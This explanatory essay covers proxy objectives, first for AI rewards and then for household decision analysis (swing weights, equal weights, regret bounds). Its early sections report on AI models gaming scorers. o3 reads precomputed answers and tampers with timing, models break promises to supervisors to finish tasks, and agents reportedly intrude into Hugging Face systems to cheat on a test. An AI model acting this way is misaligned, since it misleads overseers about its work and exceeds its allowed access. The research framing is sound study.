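The 2022 experiments had not produced a clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain over ordinary answers is roughly proportional to

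√(min(K, log M)),

where K is the divergence that the developer allows (d² in the earlier formula) and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, pushing harder cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it, but very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases it by only about 41%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. The best gold score at each size fitted the curve closely, and the fit was only slightly worse when random noise had reversed a third of the judgements. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a straight line fitted poorly. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not explain why the gold score would fall.

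### A legal model that stopped answering

A reward can also leave out the purpose of a task. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded an open model with eight billion parameters for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. They recorded whether its answers were correct but did not reward correctness. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

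After training, the model gave a properly formatted answer to only 10.9% of the questions, down from 90%. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, so it had not obviously become worse at law. However, the 65.7% figure is based on only about 35 answers.

The length limit was probably responsible. A response could have at most 256 tokens, but the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, so the answer got cut off as responses grew to fill the limit. Jargon took up the limited space, and the answer, which added nothing to the reward, nearly vanished, much as the theorem on omitted features would suggest.

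Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to avoid committing itself. A test with a higher limit would help show which explanation is right. Either way, the study demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often commercial developers make such mistakes, because Sahoo and Shenk made the reward crude on purpose.

### Cheating on tests

More capable systems can find exploits that take real skill. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program. o3's code looked up the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that o3's program appeared to take almost no time.

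METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder.

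People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which happened on rare occasions.

Reinforcement learning seems to be part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model must complete tasks from several files, but one file is empty and the automatic check looks only for an answer in the right format. In another, it must record sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones.

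One study compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of this may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to exploit it.

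It is less clear whether more capable models generally reward hack more. Rogero cites one report that found they mostly do, except for GPT models, and a benchmark that found the opposite.

### Instructions as proxies

A user's request is also a proxy, with the same flaw as Alice's instruction to Bob. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) calls a prompt a "lossy projection" of what the user has in mind, because it leaves out constraints the user took for granted and alternatives the user had already rejected. Someone who asks for as much test coverage as possible may get tests that run every line of a program without checking any of the results.

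If missing information is the problem, clearer instructions should help, and they do when they name the exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly what not to do in each setting, which reduced the rate of exploitation for every model except one whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less on the coding tasks. Users can rarely give such instructions, because they would have to know the exploit beforehand.

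Giving models an acceptable way to fail can also help. When the instructions let models skip a task they could not do, the rate of invented answers for the empty file dropped below 3% for every model but one, which still invented them 7% of the time. This permission helped less on the coding tasks.

General appeals to good behaviour had much less effect in METR's experiment, which added different instructions to one programming task and ran o3 20 times with each. Rogero reproduces the results.

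| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so none of the instructions clearly helped. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tested several models on other tasks, also found that o3 often reward hacked when told not to.

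An incomplete description of the goal does not fully explain these results. After o3 produced one of its exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered no every time, even though it had produced the plan itself. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so misunderstanding may account for part of the problem.

Written instructions can also reveal what a flawed reward favours. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left a model unchanged and had other models rewrite its instructions to earn more reward. In one test, half of the questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and on those questions only the wrong answer earned a reward. Many of the rewritten instructions that led to frequent reward hacking stated the exploit plainly. Deleting those passages lowered the reward but improved performance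 on the intended task. The model that deleted them had been told which exploit to look for, so finding the passages was easier than it would usually be.

### What a trained system pursues

The slogan "you get what you optimise for" holds for best-of-n sampling and for a script that sorts listings. Training is different because it adjusts a system until it scores well on the training examples, and people then use the system on something else. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when they moved the coin.

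Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that a trained system satisfies its training objective the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error arises because a system of limited size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly. Estimation error arises because the training examples are a finite and often biased sample of the situations the system will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings for those examples. Maier and colleagues treat all three as non-negative, but optimisation error can be negative, since stopping early sometimes makes a system better on new examples. The sum of the three is never negative, and in practice it is almost never zero.

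This conclusion is modest, because an image classifier that mislabels one picture in a million also falls short of its objective. But Maier and colleagues argue that very strong optimisation would plausibly turn such gaps into severe failures, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The results on light and heavy tails show that hard optimisation can also end well. Maier and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that severe failure is the usual outcome.

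The goal an AI system learns matters more than whether it matches the intended goal exactly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had learned to pursue the approval of their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. This is hard to see in ordinary use because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

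To separate the two, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

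They ran this test on versions of o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In separate tests on coding style, the late version also followed the grader more than the early one did. Behaviour changed comparatively little between the two versions when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and company leaders.

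These versions had no safety training, so the rates do not describe o3 as OpenAI released it. The invented documents may also have had unintended effects. For example, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version below its original level, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. Even so, simply learning to finish tasks or to keep promises would hardly explain the large gap in the late version.

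The slogan therefore needs a qualification for trained systems. Training selects a system that did well on the reward, and several different aims can produce the same score. This also fits METR's results, in which o3 cheated on tests even though it received no reward for its scores. METR's explanation is that o3 had learned to cheat for higher reward in training, and that the habit carried over to similar tasks.

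### Benchmarks as targets

Developers compare models by their scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks, so they have a reason to treat the scores as targets. A high score may not reflect the ability people think it measures. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

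*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI differs from schools and businesses because benchmarks feed directly into training, so no person has to study the test and adapt to it. That can happen, but developers can also keep a test out of training.

Even scores that haven't been gamed become less useful as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high *saturation*, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to separate them reliably. A saturated benchmark may still measure the right thing.

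### Narrower metrics or explained reasons

The economist Daron Acemoglu blames imperfect metrics, such as user approval and task-completion rates, for much of the recent misconduct of AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) quotes reasoning in which the agents noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as reasons to continue. Acemoglu proposes confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and using simpler metrics that are harder to game.

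Acemoglu suspects that training one general model on a series of narrow metrics distorts its behaviour elsewhere. The 43% increase that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found outside coding is consistent with this, since much of the training was probably on coding tasks. But limiting a model to a narrow domain is not enough to prevent failure. Sahoo and Shenk's model only answered legal questions, and it failed because its very simple metric was so easy to game. Checking the answers would have fixed that for yes-or-no questions, but advice to a client is much harder to score.

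Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), a document it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The previous version was a list of standalone principles, while the new one explains why the model should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. An explanation can cover situations that nobody thought to list. If Alice had told Bob why the meeting mattered and what she was willing to risk for it, he could have ruled out the skydiving himself.

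The explanation still has to change the model's behaviour through training, and a model can learn to describe the reasons correctly without acting on them. Narrowing the task limits the damage when that happens, but removes much of what makes a general model useful.

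## How can people find out and write down what they want?

Alice could only have told Bob about the objectives she thought of. People leave out many of their objectives even when they try to list them. Decision analysts have studied how many objectives people miss and how to help them find the rest. They have also developed a method for turning the finished list into a score.

### Half of the list is missing

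Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as location and personal growth, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and matched these to the objectives they had written. A ticked objective with no match was one the student recognised as their own but had failed to write down.

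Of the 84 students in the first study, 62 filled in the forms correctly. On average, they came up with 6.0 of their relevant objectives themselves and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw the list. When they ranked their objectives, 71% found that they had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one.

The students had missed 56% of all their relevant objectives but only 28% of their top five, so they tended to remember what mattered most. In a second study, though, 70 executive MBA students ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had written themselves. Of these students, 35% had missed their most important objective. They had missed 38% of the whole top ten, so they were almost as likely to miss the top objective as the others. Bond and colleagues think the delay removed a bias in favour of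 the students' own items. It may also have made the rankings more random, which would have the same effect.

The third study tested whether people only need more time. The participants were first-year students who were then choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through and could consult other people. On average, the 28 who finished listed 6.8 of their objectives and missed 7.9. They rated the importance of the objectives they had listed at an average of 7.4 on a nine-point scale, and the ones they had missed at 6.8. Every student had the full week, so the study can't show how much the extra time helped, but it wasn't enough for them to list all their objectives.

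Some students may have ticked objectives they did not much care about, because ticking a box is easy. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and later rated these objectives as important. But the master lists contained no decoys, so nobody knows how many irrelevant objectives the students would have ticked.

The master lists also divided some objectives very finely. The one for internships had separate entries for improving one's CV, becoming more attractive to employers, working for a respected company and taking pride in a prestigious job, so a student who wrote "get a good job afterwards" may not have missed much. Bond and colleagues think students were too generous in matching single written items to several entries, which would make the students' lists look more complete than they were. However, the studies did not separate fundamental objectives from means objectives,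 and forgetting a means objective matters less if the list includes the objective it serves. They also did not test whether incomplete lists led to worse choices.

Keeney found a similar gap at Seagate, a disc drive manufacturer that had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company. In 1995 he began interviewing 12 executives for about an hour each. He prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had named only 14 of them, or 36%. Five of the 12 had not listed making significant profits. They almost certainly cared about profit, and probably left it out for the same reason that Alice didn't mention the law. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted, but they didn't each go through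 it item by item. Some of the 39 objectives may not have mattered to every executive, in which case the average executive named more than 36% of the objectives that mattered to them.

### How to find the missing objectives

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), the same researchers looked for causes and remedies. They first asked students why their lists of objectives for buying a poster had left out so many. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

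The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data. They sorted the objectives into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had written in each. In the first study, students had written an average of 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst, where an even spread would have given 1.8 and 1.4. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ranking the categories by each student's own answers creates a gap between best and worst even when recall is random. If someone has twelve objectives, three in each of four categories, and remembers six at random, the best category will contain about 2.4 of them on average and the worst about 0.6. The students may well have thought too narrowly, but chance could produce nearly all of this pattern.

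In an experiment on ways to help people identify what they want, 158 new MBA students listed their objectives in choosing a school. Those who were first given four examples missed an average of 10.8 relevant objectives, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. Examples seem to draw attention away from other objectives. Other students were given headings to write under, such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs". They listed 12.7 objectives instead of 9.2, but still missed 7.9 relevant ones, the same as students who had no help.

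In another experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, then each received one of six instructions for a second attempt.

| Instruction for the second attempt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.6 |
| Most people miss over half, so think harder and add any more | 2.8 |
| The same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.6 |
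| The same warning, and add at least three | 3.1 |
| The same warning, and add at least six | 3.9 |
| The same warning, and add at least nine | 4.9 |

The warning accounted for most of the difference. People who think their list is complete have no reason to keep looking, and asking them to check it hardly changes that. The students rated their added objectives as highly as their original ones.

However, asking for nine more objectives makes the length of the list a target, and a student can reach it by splitting one objective into two, both of which would still get high ratings. The published results for this experiment count the objectives students added, not how many of the missing ones they recovered. A smaller study of 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic is somewhat reassuring. On a second attempt, with categories, they added an average of 4.5 objectives, which covered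 2.9 relevant items on the master list that their first attempt had missed.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list what they want alone, on a blank page, then assume that about half is missing and try to double the list. Categories can help them do this. They should consult friends and published checklists last, since examples can narrow their thinking. In a group, each member should make a list before any discussion. In the household, both partners would write their own lists before comparing them or opening the listings site, whose filters are also examples.

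### Objectives before options

Another reason to leave the listings site until later is that people usually find some options and only then look for criteria to judge them, according to Keeney in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*. He thinks this is backwards, because options are only worth having for what they achieve. His alternative, *value-focused thinking*, starts with what the decision maker cares about and uses it to look for options. For example, people who develop air pollution standards have usually concentrated on parts per million of various pollutants. If they asked the people affected what they valued, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs, and might think of different standards.

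Current advice follows the same order. *Add a Little Structure to Your Decision-Making* (Otto and Lee, 2026) recommends a checklist called PrOACT, which stands for problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences and trade-offs.

In an interview for Rational Reminder's *Decision Analysis and Value-focused Thinking*, Keeney gives the example of someone who wants to take an important visitor to dinner. The host asks a hotel concierge for a good restaurant nearby and books it. The food is fabulous, but the room is too loud for conversation, which ruins the evening. The host had looked for a good dinner, when the purpose was to get to know the visitor. If the host had spent a few minutes thinking about that purpose, they would have ruled out the noisy restaurant and probably thought of others.

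People don't have to finish listing their objectives before they look at options. Keeney accepts that they will go back and forth between the two, and the pros and cons of a particular option are a good source of objectives. For example, viewing a flat may remind the household that it needs room for its piano. Starting with objectives means that some are on paper before a particular flat influences which ones come to mind.

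### Asking why

The first list usually mixes fundamental objectives with means objectives. In Keeney's method, people separate them by asking why each item matters. An item is a means objective if it matters because it helps achieve another objective, and a fundamental objective if it matters for its own sake in this decision.

The chain can be long. In an example from the Journal of Petroleum Technology, a company building a pipeline wants its workers to follow authorised safety procedures. That helps ensure good construction, which helps prevent accidents once the pipeline is running. Preventing accidents serves two fundamental objectives, saving lives and protecting the environment. It also keeps the pipeline running, which reduces repair costs and increases revenue.

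Suppose the household has written "short commute", "evenings free", "near the station", "low rent", "low heating bills", "quiet street", "sleep well" and "a room for grandmother". It wants to be near the station for the short commute, and wants the short commute because it leaves more of the day free. It wants a quiet street to sleep well. Low rent and low heating bills are both parts of low cost. After a few rounds of this, the eight items have become four fundamental objectives: low cost, little time lost to travel, undisturbed nights and enough space.

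Means objectives help people think of options. Once the household knows that it wants to save time, rather than to live near the station, it can consider a flat further out on a faster line, or one with a train where somebody can read. Only the fundamental objectives should go into the score, because scoring a means objective as well as the one it serves counts the same benefit twice. If the household scored flats on both distance to the station and commuting time, a flat by the station would earn points twice for saving the same ten minutes.

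A complete list of objectives is often too long to score, but not all of them need to go into the calculation. Bond and colleagues imagine a decision with 30 objectives, of which 19 help to create options, 8 help to eliminate obviously poor ones, and 5 are used in the formal comparison.

### Choosing a measure

Each fundamental objective in the comparison needs a measure. A *natural* measure is a familiar unit that captures the objective directly, such as euros per month for cost. A *constructed* measure is a scale made for the purpose. For quiet, the household could define 0 as "noise wakes someone most nights", 50 as "about once a week" and 100 as "almost never". A *proxy* measure is indirect, such as the number of lorries that use the street. Decision analysts use "proxy" for the measure of a single objective, but in the broader sense the household's overall score is also a proxy.

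According to *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005), a good measure is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A letting agent can exploit the ambiguity in "commuting time" unless the household specifies door to door at eight in the morning. Sometimes improving one of these qualities weakens another. The scale for quiet is direct, but nobody can observe a month of nights in a ten-minute viewing. The household can count lorries instead, which is more operational but less direct.

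*Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) found that people gave indirect measures too much weight, which led to substantially worse choices. To weight a lorry count correctly, the household has to judge both how much it cares about sleep and how well the count predicts bad nights, and it is easy to forget the second. If a 20-point difference in the lorry score corresponds on average to a 10-point difference in quiet, the lorry score should get half the weight that quiet itself would get.

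The household then has to convert every measure to the same scale. Suppose it gives 0 points to the worst level it would accept and 100 to the best level it could realistically find. The scale might then run from €1,500 to €1,000 a month for cost, from 60 to 10 minutes each way for the commute, and from 30 to 80 square metres for space. With equal steps in between, a flat for €1,300 scores 40 on cost. The steps need not be equal. If the last ten minutes of a long journey are the most tiring, cutting them should earn more points.

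### Weights from swings

The final step is to decide how much each objective counts. A common formula for this adds up the weighted scores:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ).

Here v₁(x₁) is the option's score on the first objective, w₁ is that objective's weight, and all the weights add up to 1.

Parnell and Trainor (2009) explain in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that people cannot set the weights by asking which objective is most important, because the question has no definite meaning until they know how much of each objective is at stake. Someone may sincerely say that sleep is more important than money, yet refuse to pay €400 a month to avoid being woken one extra night a year.

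*Swing weights* solve this by comparing specific improvements. The household imagines a flat with the worst acceptable level of everything: €1,500 a month, an hour from work, noisy most nights and 30 square metres. It then chooses the one feature it would most like to raise to its best level. Suppose it chooses to cut the rent to €1,000. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The household decides that cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 10 and having quieter nights would each be worth about 71% as much, and an extra 50 square metres about 43% as much. Dividing the points (100, 71, 71 and 43) by their total of 285 gives weights of 0.35 for cost, 0.25 for the commute, 0.25 for quiet and 0.15 for space.

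These weights are valid only for these ranges. If every flat on the market were between 30 and 40 minutes from work, the commute swing would be only a fifth as large. It would get about 14 points instead of 71, and its weight would drop from 0.25 to about 0.06, even though the household's feelings about commuting had not changed. Parnell and Trainor report that their students say they understand this and then go back to weighting by importance.

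Weights are abstract, so it helps to convert them into prices. A weight of 0.35 over a range of €500 makes one euro worth 0.0007, and a weight of 0.25 over 50 minutes makes one minute worth 0.005. These weights imply that the household is willing to pay about €7 a month for each minute cut from the journey. With twenty return trips a month, that is nearly €11 for each hour saved. If this seems far too much or too little, the household should change the weights before it looks at the results.

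### Three flats

The household now has three flats to compare. A costs €1,300 a month and is ten minutes from work, on a very noisy street. B is quiet, with an average cost and commute. C is the cheapest and is an hour from work.

| | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.35 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Commute | 0.25 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0.25 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Space | 0.15 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
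| Weighted total | | 43.5 | 66.0 | 57.5 |

For B, the weighted total is 0.35 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.15 × 60 = 66. Sorting by commute alone would select A, which has the lowest total of the three. If the weighted total exactly measured what the household wants, choosing A would mean a regret of 22.5 points.

The total is still a proxy, and surprise at the result can be useful. If B comes out on top and both partners feel disappointed, they may have left something out. Keeney says in the interview that he has had decisions in which a new objective occurred to him late and settled the matter at once. The household should add such an objective to the list and score all three flats on it, since changing B's scores until the total feels right would defeat the purpose. (Some psychologists think that preferences form partly through choosing, in which case any list is provisional.)

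### How much precision is worth having

The weights were the hardest part to produce and look the least reliable, but B still scores highest with equal weights: the totals are 42.5 for A, 65 for B and 52.5 for C. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that this is common. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a set of measures, such as a student's later success from test scores, earlier grades and references. These included asking human judges, calculating the weights that best fitted past cases, and the simplest method, which was to put all the measures on a common scale and add them up with equal weights.

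The figures below are correlations between the predictions and actual outcomes. The figures for fitted weights come from cases not used to calculate the weights.

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

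Equal weights beat the judges every time, and beat fitted weights in two cases out of three. The exception had by far the largest sample, 861 patients. Fitted weights need a lot of data because in small samples they also fit chance patterns. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing which variables to look at and whether more of each is better or worse, but bad at combining them, so he recommends having people choose the variables and then adding them up.

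In his crudest example, the score is how often a couple make love minus how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more. Harford (2026) adds in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that researchers should ask about happiness before the couples start counting, because the count can influence the answer. One woman decided to divorce after seeing her own totals.

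Dawes's evidence is about prediction, where the outcome later shows which weights were best. When the household chooses a flat, the weights express what it wants, and no later event can prove them right, so the finding that equal weights beat expert judges doesn't directly apply. The mathematics still applies, though. Near the best weights, moderate changes make little difference to the scores, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum".

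In the example of the three flats, random weights on all four objectives work better than correct weights on only two. If the household drew its four weights at random, with every combination equally likely, B would still win 68% of the time. Now suppose that it remembers only two of its four objectives, roughly the share that the students remembered, but gives those two exactly the right relative weights. B wins with only two of the six possible pairs. With cost and commute alone the household would rent A, and with cost and quiet alone it would rent C. The size of the advantage depends on the example, because B is decent at everything and so does well under most weightings, but the happiness and beauty example supports the same conclusion.

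Dawes also describes a public decision that equal weights helped to settle. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents said the new bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides called ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The answers were stopping the attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. The experts then rated each bullet on all three without discussing policy. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

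The weights were less equal than they seem, because the ratings for injury and for bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Counting them separately gave about two thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single scale. Separating the objectives from the technical ratings probably did more to end the dispute than the choice of weights. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any sensible set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

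### When the weights matter

Equal weights work well only under certain conditions. The list has to contain the right objectives, each score has to run in the right direction, and the scores have to be on comparable scales. The objectives also should not pull strongly against each other. Suppose one partner gives twice as much weight to objective X as to Y, and the other does the reverse. If r is the correlation between X and Y across the available flats, measured on standardised scales, the correlation between the partners' total scores is

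(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

When X and Y are unrelated, this is 0.80, so the partners will mostly agree about which flats are good. At r = −0.5 it drops to 0.50. At r = −0.8 it is zero, so one partner's ranking can't be used to predict the other's.

Strong negative correlations are typical of shortlists. Across a whole city, some flats are bad in every way, and a household would reject them whatever the weights. Once those are gone, the remaining flats that are better on one measure tend to be worse on another. Among the three flats, cost and commute are perfectly negatively correlated, with every 30 points gained on cost matched by a loss of 50 on the commute. B is good enough on both, but if another tenant takes it, the household has to choose between A and C. Raising the weight of the commute from 0.25 to just over 0.34 then changes its choice from C to A.

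No set of weights will help if the formula is wrong. Adding up scores assumes that enough of one thing can always make up for a lack of another. If the grandmother cannot climb stairs, a fourth-floor flat without a lift is useless for her visits however cheap it is, and the household should exclude it before scoring. It should also exclude any flat that falls below the level it defined as the worst acceptable on any criterion.

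People who find it hard to judge swings precisely can often manage by ranking them. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas that turn a ranking into weights, using a large sample of weights from real decision makers. One of the simpler formulas makes each weight 0.716 times the one before. If the household ranks the swings as cost, commute, quiet and space, the formula gives weights of 0.39, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14. These are fairly close to the household's own weights, and B again scores highest, with 65 points.

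A quick calculation can show whether more precise weights would change the choice. If the household raises the weight on cost and reduces the others in proportion, B stays ahead of C until cost reaches about 0.49. If it raises the weight on the commute in the same way, B stays ahead of A until the commute reaches about 0.48. If one partner thinks cost deserves 0.25 and the other 0.45, but they agree on the proportions of the rest, both would choose B and wouldn't need to settle the disagreement.

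For groups that disagree more widely, Parnell and Trainor suggest that each person spread 100 points over the swings, those with the most unusual answers explain them, and everyone vote again. If differences remain, the group should test whether they change the preferred option, which they often don't. Keeney says that very few decisions are worth optimising at all. In his view, someone with 15 options who reliably eliminates the worst ten and picks at random from the other five would do much better than people usually do by taking the first option that seems good enough.

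## Does defining the goal first reduce regret?

The household put a good deal of work into its list, measures and weights, and could have spent that time viewing flats. Whether the work reduces regret depends on whether regret means a calculated loss or a feeling. Mathematics can show how much a better proxy limits the loss. Randomised trials, mostly with patients, have found little or no effect on felt regret on average.

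### A proxy that is never far wrong

If every available flat's score is within ε (the Greek letter epsilon) of its value by the goal, the regret from choosing the flat with the highest score is at most 2ε. To prove this, let a be the best flat by the goal and b the flat the household chooses.

1. The proxy underrates a by at most ε, so M(a) ≥ G(a) − ε.
2. The household chose b for its score, so M(b) ≥ M(a).
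3. The proxy overrates b by at most ε, so G(b) ≥ M(b) − ε.

Putting these together gives

G(b) ≥ M(b) − ε ≥ M(a) − ε ≥ G(a) − 2ε,

so the regret, G(a) − G(b), is at most 2ε. The earlier limit of 0.1 for errors of up to 0.05 is an instance of this.

Regret can be as large as the bound allows. If ε is 5, a flat worth 80 and a flat worth 70 may both score 75. The household might then pick the worse one and have a regret of 10.

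The household can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop refining its score. Flat B scores 66 points and flat C scores 57.5. If no score is off by more than 4 points, B is worth at least 62 and C at most 61.5, so B is the better flat and a more exact score would not change the choice.

A sharper version of the bound uses only the discrepancies of the two flats:

regret ≤ ξ(b) − ξ(a).

This follows from step 2 if we write each score as G + ξ. For example, if the household forgot quiet, which has a weight of 0.25, its score would be 25 points too low for the quietest flats and correct for the noisiest, so its regret could reach 25. If it instead remembered all four objectives but shifted 0.05 of the weight from cost to commute, the error would lie between −5 and 5, and its regret could not exceed 10.

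A smaller ε lowers the upper bound on regret but may not lower the regret itself, because someone with a crude rule may still pick the best flat by luck.

### One bad error among a thousand options

The bound requires a limit on the largest error; a small average error is not enough. Suppose a household is choosing among 1,000 flats. The proxy is exact for 999 of them, whose values range from 20 to 80. The last flat is worth 0, but the proxy scores it 100. The household therefore picks it and has a regret of 80, even though the average error is only 0.1.

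Another proxy might be wrong by 5 points for every flat, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its average error is fifty times as large, but the household can never lose more than 10 points by relying on it.

The direction of the error also affects the regret. If the proxy is exact for every flat except the best, which it underrates by 100, the household takes the second-best flat. If the best is worth 80 and the second-best 79, the regret is 1. Underrating a single option never causes more regret than the gap between the best and the next best. Overrating one can cause much more, because the household may choose the worst option and lose the whole difference between it and the best.

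Random checks are a poor way to find such an error. If the household inspects 50 of the 1,000 flats at random, it has a 95% chance of missing the overrated one. It will find the error at once if it views the flat with the highest score before signing.

### Sequences of decisions

The 2ε bound covers a single choice from a fixed set of options, but often one choice affects which options are available later. A household that signs a two-year lease, for example, can't take a better flat that comes up in the spring. Reinforcement learning deals with problems of this kind. Its options are *policies*, rules for what to do in every situation, and the value of a policy is the total reward expected from following it, with later rewards counting for less.

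*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to measure how far a proxy reward is from the true one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the best policy. Also, two tiny rewards with opposite signs are almost equal but rank the policies in opposite orders.

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and the calculation has three steps:

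1. Remove differences that cannot affect how the rewards rank policies. For example, one reward may give points early for reaching a promising position and take them back later.
2. Rescale both rewards to the same overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

A distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For larger distances there is a guarantee similar to the 2ε bound. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the proxy rates at least as highly. The loss, judged by the true reward, is at most

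U × (value of the best policy − value of the worst) × distance,

where U is a constant that does not depend on which two rewards are compared.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. If the distance is large, the proxy always favours some switch that loses a lot of true reward. An optimiser may never make that switch, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible but not certain.

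In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure of the distance between rewards correlated at 0.86 with actual regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. It was less exact in a simulated reaching task, where the distances had to be estimated from samples. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, with the exact opposite of the true reward furthest away at 1.7.

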